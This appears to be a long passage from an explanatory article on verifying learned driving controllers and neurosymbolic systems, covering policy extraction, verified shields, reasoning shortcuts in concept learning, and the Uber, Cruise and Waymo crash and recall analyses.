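The pooled figure is calculated correctly, but from a model in which the lighting can change at random at every step. It is about ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for the dark.

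Separate models solve this problem for lighting, but someone has to think of the conditions that matter and collect labelled images for each. Fog, snow and wet tarmac might each need a separate set.

Watson and colleagues also found a way to analyse long journeys without knowing the order of the conditions. Suppose that in every condition, an aircraft that starts a stretch in an acceptable situation fails with a probability of at most ε, and is otherwise in an acceptable situation again at the end. (Here "acceptable situation" means a set of probability distributions over the aircraft's possible states.) Then the probability of failure over k stretches, in any order, is at most

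1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If ε is 0.03, the limit for ten stretches is about 0.26. The rule is often too pessimistic, but it means the engineer doesn't have to check every possible sequence. Preparing the models took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for a simulated model racing car.

A closed-loop analysis of the racing car found that, when the car started near the middle of the track and facing forwards, its worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. Watson and colleagues suggest that the car might be acceptable to run on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives an anticlockwise one.

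The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of images. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as "right", but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but it couldn't analyse more than four steps within a two-hour limit. To get even that far, they removed the transitions that never occurred in the data. In the one case they could compare, removing them made very little difference.

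### Replacing the policy with a program

If a network is too complicated to verify, another option is to train a simpler model to imitate it and verify that model instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained policy. A decision tree chooses an action by checking a series of simple conditions, such as whether the ball in Pong is to the left of the paddle.

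VIPER works as follows:

1. The current tree controls the system. (In the first round, the network does.)
2. The program records the states that come up and the action the network would take in each.
3. It trains a new tree on all the records so far, giving more weight to states in which a bad action would cost a lot of reward.
4. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The tree takes control so that it can learn what to do in the states its mistakes lead to, which the network would never have reached. The weighting keeps the tree small because the tree doesn't have to copy the network exactly in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

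One of Bastani and colleagues' test cases was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to stop a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The state consists of five numbers, which give the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Within each region of the state space, both the tree and the ball's movement follow linear formulas, so a standard solver can check all the possibilities. They used the solver to check whether a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the ball will keep returning and the player will never lose.

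The tree had achieved a perfect score in play, but the solver found a starting position from which it loses. A slightly longer paddle fixed the problem. A proof is therefore worth attempting even when the test results look perfect.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees for the original Atari Pong and for balancing a pole on a moving cart. All the trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned as much reward as the networks, but the proofs were narrower. For Atari Pong, the researchers didn't have a model of how the game works, so they could check only that small changes to the state don't change the tree's action. For the cart, they used a linear approximation of the pole's movement to check that it stays up for the first ten steps, and a more accurate approximation to calculate a region from which it returns to balance.

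Larger tasks are likely to be harder. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER can handle only a fixed set of separate actions, such as left, right and stay, and its deep trees are too complicated for a person to follow. A solver can still check these trees, but they lose one of the usual advantages of a tree, which is that people can understand it.

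### Keeping the network and verifying its backup

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method that keeps the network and pairs it with a simpler program that is easy to verify. The program has a set of safe states that it can never leave, even under the worst behaviour the environment model allows. Before each action, a monitor works out which states the network's choice could lead to. If all of them are in the safe set, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program chooses the action instead.

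The car in the earlier example approaches a blocked crossing at 14 metres per second and needs 14 metres to stop. The backup program brakes, and the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. If the network selects an action that holds the car's speed for another half second, the action would take the car 7 metres closer to the crossing. From 25 metres away, the car would have 18 metres left, so the monitor allows the action. From 20 metres away, it would have only 13, so the backup program brakes instead.

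This resembles the Simplex architecture, but REVEL also improves the backup during training. It begins with a safe backup program written by hand and trains a network to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then improves the network while the program and the monitor stay fixed. Next, REVEL builds a better program that imitates the improved system, proves the new program safe, and repeats the process with it. The program divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each, which keeps the proofs manageable. REVEL never has to verify the network, and every policy it uses during training is safe if the model is right.

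Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. It kept training safe in many cases where an established safe-learning method didn't, and its policies outperformed those trained with a fixed backup. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they also derived a limit on the performance lost. The limit rises with the share of time the backup is in control, because the network learns nothing useful from actions it didn't choose.

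Planning for the worst case can also make the car brake earlier than it needs to. If the crossing might be wet and the car can count on braking at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 7, it must allow 19.6 metres to stop. REVEL would then make it brake at 25 metres, even on a dry day. The method also needs a formula for the worst case, which is reasonable to expect for a car's brakes but much harder to write for a pedestrian's behaviour.

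The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of how far researchers have scaled proofs of this kind. In one of its problem sets, Cersyve, networks mark which states are safe, and the verifier must show that the system never leaves them. Unlike a typical robustness problem, each problem includes the controller and the system's dynamics, and the proof must cover every state within the stated bounds. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. The largest image classifier in the competition is more than 30,000 times bigger, but its problems concern only small changes to individual images.

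VIPER, REVEL and Cersyve take a short list of numbers as input, such as the position of a ball or the distance to a crossing, and their proofs assume those numbers are correct. In a car with cameras, another network has to supply the numbers.

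## Do the symbols in the rules mean what their names say?

When a network supplies a fact such as "pedestrian" to a rule, its training determines what that fact means, even though whoever wrote the rule chose the name. Researchers call such named facts "concepts" and use "symbol grounding" for the problem of tying each concept to the right thing in the world.

The obvious solution is to train the network on images in which people have labelled every concept, but this is expensive. A driving image may need 20 or more labels, while a recording of what the driver did costs almost nothing. Builders therefore often train the network through the rules. The network outputs concepts, the rules turn them into a decision, and training corrects the network only if the decision was wrong. A system trained this way can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the rules produce correct decisions from concepts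 that don't match their names.

### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem using the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the car's network has learned to swap the two concepts.

| What is there | What the network reports | What the rule decides | Correct decision |
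|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

Every decision is correct, so training has nothing to correct.

Suppose a company reuses the network in an ambulance and adds an exception that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. During an emergency, the ambulance approaches a green light while someone is crossing. The network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the exception applies and the ambulance drives at the person. At a red light with nobody around, the network reports a pedestrian and the ambulance waits. In both cases, the rules are right and the software applies them correctly.

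A complete swap is only one of the possible shortcuts. If there is no pedestrian and no red light, the network has to report neither for the car to go. In each of the other three situations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will still stop. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reporting always lead to the correct decision, and only one is intended. If the car also needed a green light before it could go, seven of the eight combinations of the three concepts would mean "stop", and there would be 7⁷ = 823,543 such ways.

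### Why more data may not help

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) identified four factors that determine whether a system can learn a shortcut: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the class of networks.

The swap is possible because the rules can give the same decision for different facts. If the car had to output "stop for a pedestrian", "stop for a red light" or "stop for both", each output would fit only one combination of concepts, so swapping pedestrians and red lights would produce errors that training could correct.

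Handwritten digits illustrate the effect of the data. Suppose a network has to recognise single digits, but its training data give only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. More images of the same two sums won't change this, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the value of 5, then 4 and 3, and finally 2.

New combinations can't always help, though. The table for the car already covers every combination of the two concepts, and the swapped network gets them all right, so it would do just as well with any number of dashcam images.

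The objective matters because it usually measures only the decisions. The class of networks also matters, since a large network that takes the whole image as input is flexible enough to learn any of the 27 ways of reporting. If one network received only the traffic light and another only the road, a pedestrian couldn't cause the first to report a red light.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested whether symbols mean what their names say in three methods for combining networks and rules, using two tasks whose training data covered every combination of concepts. For each method and task, they kept training models until 30 fitted the data almost perfectly. In one task, determining whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, all 90 models learned shortcuts. In the other, adding two digits, 83–100% did, depending on the method. A network that sees both digits at once can, for example,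 swap the left and right digits without changing the sum. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut.

### How large the gap is in practice

BDD-OIA is a collection of real dashcam images. For each image, a system has to decide whether the car may move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. People have labelled 21 concepts in each image, so researchers can check the system's concepts as well as its decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of such tests called rsbench. It includes SDD-OIA, a simulated version of BDD-OIA in which researchers can control what appears in each scene and change the traffic rules.

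The table shows how DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to ProbLog, performed when trained without concept labels. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there. The BDD-OIA scores come from the 2023 study and the others from Bortolotti and colleagues.

| Task | F1 for decisions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits, trained only on even pairs and odd pairs | 94 | 6 |
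| Judging whether two pictures of shapes follow the same pattern | 87 | 25 |
| SDD-OIA (simulated traffic) | 80 | 49 |
| BDD-OIA (real traffic) | 71 | 39 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap on BDD-OIA. Some concepts are hard to see, and the labels for left turns are poor. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60. But the network trained through the rules scored 21 points lower, and for some decisions it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the image.

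Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the ambulance scenario on SDD-OIA. When they added the emergency exception, DeepProbLog's decision score fell from 80 to 62. Bad concepts probably explain much of this drop, but the model with the best concept score, 61, also got worse. This was a different type of model, trained with concept labels for about 700 examples, and its decision score fell from 60 to 45. Bortolotti and colleagues think the part of this model that turns concepts into decisions was too simple for the task even before they changed the rules.

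The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which a learner has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. A reward machine tracks its progress, and a network learns to recognise the objects from the rewards alone. Because the learner can collect the pickaxe and gem in either order, the network can swap their names. The swap doesn't affect how well the learner plays that game, but it can cause failures if someone reuses the network for a task that requires only the gem.

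### What happens to proofs and explanations

Suppose an engineer proves that the ambulance never moves while "pedestrian" is true. The proof also holds for the swapped network, because it concerns only the symbol inside the system. But in that network, "pedestrian" means "red light". The proof therefore shows that the ambulance never passes a red light, even though the exception was meant to let it, and doesn't show that the ambulance stops for pedestrians.

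Explanations have the same weakness. If the car stops for a pedestrian and a passenger asks why, the system will give a red light as the reason. This explanation correctly describes the calculation but misdescribes the street, so it may mislead an auditor who reads it later. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a correct answer doesn't establish that a system interpreted its symbols as the user intended.

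Engineers can find a swap by comparing the network's outputs with the labels on a set of images. A simpler check is to count the different combinations of concepts the network outputs. This reveals a network that classifies everything as a red light, but it misses a clean swap, because the swapped network produces as many combinations as the correct one.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares several remedies. The scores are for DeepProbLog and come from the 2023 experiments.

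| Remedy | Main cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People have to label many images | On BDD-OIA, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5 and the decision score fell from 71.4 to 68.2 |
| Train on several tasks | Someone has to find suitable tasks and collect correct answers for each | On a digit task, the concept score was 0 with sums alone, 38 with products alone and 99.8 with both |
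| Encourage varied reports | Very little | On BDD-OIA, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 48.1 and the decision score from 71.4 to 72.1 |
| Change the rules | An expert's time | No benchmark results in the 2026 overview |
| Train an ensemble | Training 5–10 networks instead of one | Uncertainty rises for ambiguous concepts, but the shortcuts remain |

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but labels for some combinations of concepts don't guarantee correct predictions for the others. BDD-OIA's 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million combinations, and although many never occur on a road, the dataset has only about 16,000 training images. On the task with even and odd digits, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The score rose to 88 when Marconato and colleagues also encouraged the network to vary its concept predictions, and to 96 when the network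 had to reconstruct the image as well.

Builders can also train the concept network on labels and then freeze it, as Yang and colleagues did with the obstacle detectors for their shields. On BDD-OIA, this gave about the same concept score as labelling during training, but a decision score of only 64.8. Training through the rules had apparently improved the decisions partly by distorting what the concepts meant. A large vision-language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but the network would also learn that model's mistakes.

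Training on several tasks works only if the tasks expose different errors. In the example with the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, suppose the network must also output whether the first digit is larger. It can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. If the second task is the product instead of the comparison, that misreading fails, but the network can still swap 4 with 5 or 3 with 2. Only the three tasks together rule out every reading except the intended one. For the car, the ambulance's exception would make a useful second task. The correct decision in an emergency depends only on whether a pedestrian is there, so the network would have to report pedestrians correctly. Only four of the 27 ways of reporting would remain possible. The three wrong ones would misreport the light only when a pedestrian was present, which is harmless under these two rules. But the builders would need examples of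 emergencies with pedestrians on the road, and would have to think of the exception before training.

Changing the rules can take much less work. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a light can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses at a green light, a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights will output both colours and break this rule. This requires training data that includes such scenes, and the network could still classify a red light as a pedestrian. Some tasks don't allow such changes. For example, adding a rule to arithmetic would change what addition means.

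An ensemble addresses the overconfidence of single networks. Suppose the training data give no reason to prefer "pedestrian" or "red light" as the name for something in the road. Giving each a probability of 50% would best reflect that uncertainty. But most of these systems treat concepts as independent, so applying the rule would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is there, and only 0.75 that the car stops. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards certainty about one name, which may be the wrong one.

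A method called BEARS trains several networks to make correct decisions while differing as much as possible in the concepts they detect. If one of two networks detects only a pedestrian and the other only a red light, both lead to "stop". The average decision is certain, but the average probability of each concept is 50%, which is a sign that neither name can be trusted. Engineers can then label the concepts on which the networks differ first. Agreement is less informative, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

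Two recent papers try to do without concept labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses general knowledge about how concepts are related to make some combinations more likely than others during training. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) encourages a one-to-one match between the network's outputs and the concepts. This should discourage a network from reporting everything as a red light, but it doesn't rule out swapping two concepts, because a swap is also a one-to-one match.

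### Testing the rules before training

Before training a model, engineers can use countrss, a tool in rsbench, to count the shortcuts a task permits. For the task with three bits, it found 24 shortcuts when the training data covered every combination and 192 when the data contained only one example.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a method that searches for alternative meanings directly:

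1. An engineer lists the network's outputs, the meaning each should have, and the constraints that the rules and training examples impose.
2. The program checks that the intended meanings satisfy the constraints.
3. A logic solver looks for any other assignment of meanings that also satisfies them.
4. If there is none, the task has no shortcuts of this kind. Otherwise, the program can fix the meaning of one output and search again.

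For example, suppose that four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and the only constraints are that each number is used once, the first and last outputs add up to 3, and the middle two also add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

Checking only whether two meanings can be swapped can miss other wrong assignments that satisfy the constraints. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy all the constraints.

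Takemura and colleagues tested the method on eight rsbench tasks, including the six below. The last column shows how many meanings their main repair method had to fix when outputs were allowed to share a meaning.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs can share a meaning | Shortcuts if they can't | Meanings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
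| Even and odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

Each search took about half a second or less. On BDD-OIA, however, the program removed the shortcuts only by fixing the meanings of all 21 outputs, so the rules did not replace any human labels. It is unclear why the repair failed on SDD-OIA, since fixing all 21 outputs there should also leave only the intended assignment.

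The solver stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000, and the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for the driving and shape tasks. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would also hold for the full training set, but a high count might not. Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard in general as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

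The method also considers only fixed changes of meaning, so it doesn't cover a network that reports pedestrians correctly except when the light is red. Its theory covers only those fixed changes in which no two outputs share a meaning. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) addresses which properties of the rules are sufficient to determine the concepts, a question that Takemura and colleagues left open.

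If a task has no shortcuts, a network is guaranteed to have learned the correct concepts only when all its decisions are correct. DeepProbLog's decision score on BDD-OIA was 71, so even without shortcuts, engineers would have to compare its concepts with labelled images.

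## How can sound parts produce a wrong decision together?

A system can make a wrong decision even if every concept in it matches its name, because the designers of each part have to make assumptions about the other parts. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two crashes in which such assumptions failed. They found no broken sensor or computer in either case.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and a supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. It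 was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. The woman was crossing from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the label and the object's earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, while it predicted that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

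| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
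| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, and each new label left the software with only one, so it usually predicted that the woman would stand still. When a label lasted long enough to give her a direction, the software applied its rule for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would travel straight up the left lane. It never predicted that she would walk to the right, although the sensors had been tracking her for more than four seconds. A steady "pedestrian" label could have led to a correct prediction, but the software never gave her that label. According to the NTSB, its design didn't account for jaywalking.

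At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and Uber's rule for emergencies took effect. The rule applied when preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake if it could prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

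The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, but looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Most of these design choices are defensible on their own. An object with a new label may be a different object, so its old track could mislead. Most unknown objects on a road probably are stationary, and most bicycles do follow their lane. Uber held back braking because it worried about false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended a test car.

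The emergency rule was flawed because its one-second wait began only when braking within the limits was already too weak to prevent a collision. If the hazard was real and stayed in the way, braking within the same limits would be even less adequate a second later. The wait could therefore help only if the alarm was false, the hazard moved or the operator acted, but the operator got no alert when the wait began.

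A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the earlier predictions mattered. At 2.5 seconds, the woman was about 48 metres ahead, and the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. At 1.2 seconds, she was only about 22 metres ahead. Braking then, without the wait, would still have left the car hitting her at 30 to 35 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept it from reaching full force in time. The changing labels had already delayed braking for too long for the car to stop within its limits, so removing the wait alone would not have prevented the crash.

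Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the wait, and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes too, so the test doesn't show how much each one helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

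### San Francisco, 2023

The car in Tempe braked too late. A robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision on 2 October 2023, then moved again with a pedestrian underneath it.

Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that operated the robotaxi, published a partly redacted analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The pedestrian had crossed the robotaxi's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's, so it didn't predict that the Nissan would hit her.

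The Nissan threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. These are the main events that followed, timed from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands about 6.5 metres ahead, the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
| −0.3 | The software correctly labels her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
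| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software infers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on what the car had hit and where the impact was. It inferred the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. The car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, leaving only a raised leg visible, towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software inferred that she was beside the car. It treated the collision as a side impact and chose a less severe response, stopping in the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it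 would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response should have kept it where it was. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the location as a stopping place. If either the impact position or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

Uncertainty about what the car had hit did no harm at this stage, because Cruise had programmed the software to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. Cruise had no equally cautious rule for uncertainty about where the person was.

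Pulling over is often sensible, since a stationary car can block traffic or emergency vehicles, and Cruise had attracted heavy criticism for cars that did. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this name is misleading, because it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and getting there can be more dangerous than staying put. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. Staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, which left them no time to help.

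### Waymo's school buses, 2025 and 2026

A change to one part can also make an unchanged part behave badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes such a case. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while the bus was still displaying its signals.

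Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it hadn't previously made them pass school buses they were waiting for. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way by driving it past the bus.

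Testers could reasonably have approved the feature after trying it with the old predictions. A test of the new predictor that measured only average accuracy might not have revealed the problem either. Testers would have had to run the feature and the new predictor together at a stopped school bus to find it.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. In November it updated the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over not blocking other vehicles. The recall covered 3,067 cars.

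This didn't end the incidents. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waiting for a human, as Koopman recommended for Cruise, gave the car time but also exposed it to human error. Requiring stronger evidence for driving on than for staying stopped would have been safer.

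In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This suggests that the ranking of the two rules wasn't the only cause, though it doesn't mean that incidents became more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update.

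### When a system discards its doubts

In the Cruise collision, the system converted an uncertain position into a definite label, "side impact", and used that label to select its response. Choosing the most likely label works well when both kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but after a collision they aren't.

Suppose the software gives a 70% probability that the person is beside the car and a 30% probability that they are in front of it or underneath. Pulling over does 100 units of harm if the person is in front or underneath and none otherwise, while staying put always does 1 unit by blocking traffic. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for pulling over and 1 for staying. Pulling over is better only if the probability that the person is in front or underneath is below 1%. If the software passes on only the most likely label, the car would pull over at 30%, or even at 49%. It is unclear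 from the public version of Exponent's analysis whether Cruise's software calculated such probabilities.

In another case, on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo improved both the recognition and the priorities. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so they no longer have to be sure before they respond.

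But a cautious half-measure can still be unsafe. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The resulting recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Detecting the water didn't help because the car didn't respond suitably. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was more likely on such roads.

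### When the policy and its check share a fault

A separate check seems to offer very strong protection if its errors are independent of the policy's. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 decisions, and a check misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The probability that a dangerous action gets through is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose both rely on the same list of detected objects. Once in 10,000 decisions, a pedestrian is missing from the list, so the policy proposes driving on and the check finds nothing wrong. The probability of failure becomes

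0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. A fault that sounds rare has made the system about 100 times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested.

Testing the parts separately could easily miss this. The shared fault raises the policy's error rate only from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 decisions. If engineers test the check by inserting dangerous actions but leave the object list intact, it would still catch 99.9% of the errors. On the road, however, it would miss about 9% of the policy's errors, because real errors also come from the faulty list.

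The table compares ways of improving the system. Separate sensors give the check its own source of information. The last row assumes that one in ten perception faults affects both sources.

| Arrangement | Failures per million decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 |
| Shared object list | 101 |
| Shared list, with a check that misses only one in a million ordinary errors | 100 |
| Separate sensors, no faults in common | 1.1 |
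| Separate sensors, one fault in ten in common | 11 |

Making the check itself 1,000 times more reliable hardly reduces the total failure rate. Giving it another source of information reduces the rate a great deal, but faults common to the sources soon account for most of the failures that remain. Engineers therefore need to know how often the sources fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

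### What separate sensors and models can repair

Combining sensors helps most when their weaknesses have different physical causes. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. In San Francisco, the wheel-speed sensors didn't need a view of the pedestrian. One wheel's rotation didn't match the others', which triggered a safeguard meant for malfunctions and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

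However, several sensors don't guarantee several independent judgements. The Uber car had lidar, radar and cameras, but their data went into one labelling process and one set of path predictions. In San Francisco, a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected them but didn't label or track them, so the images had no effect on the decision to pull over.

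The Volvo in Tempe had a more independent check, its factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Adding an independent check can create new interactions that engineers have to design and test.

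Designers also have to decide what the system does when two sources disagree. If each source wrongly reports an obstacle once in 10,000 decisions, independently of the other, a car that brakes whenever either reports one will brake unnecessarily about twice as often as it would with one source. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but the car would not brake for an obstacle that either source missed. Uber faced the same trade-off when it held back the brakes.

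A second model is usually less independent than a second sensor of a different kind, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Different designs and training data should reduce the number of shared mistakes, but they can't remove an assumption shared by the teams that build the models. A second network that used Cruise's map would have been given the same mislabelled lane edge.

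Better perception also can't correct a wrong priority. Even if ten detectors had identified a school bus's extended stop arm, Waymo's 2025 software could still have driven the car past the bus to get out of the way.

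## What do tests and field data show?

Engineers can look for faults like these by running the whole system many times, in simulation or on the road, and counting the failures. But when the failures that matter are rare, a faulty system can complete many runs without one, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

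(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a car passes 3,000 test crossings without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails at most about once in 1,000.

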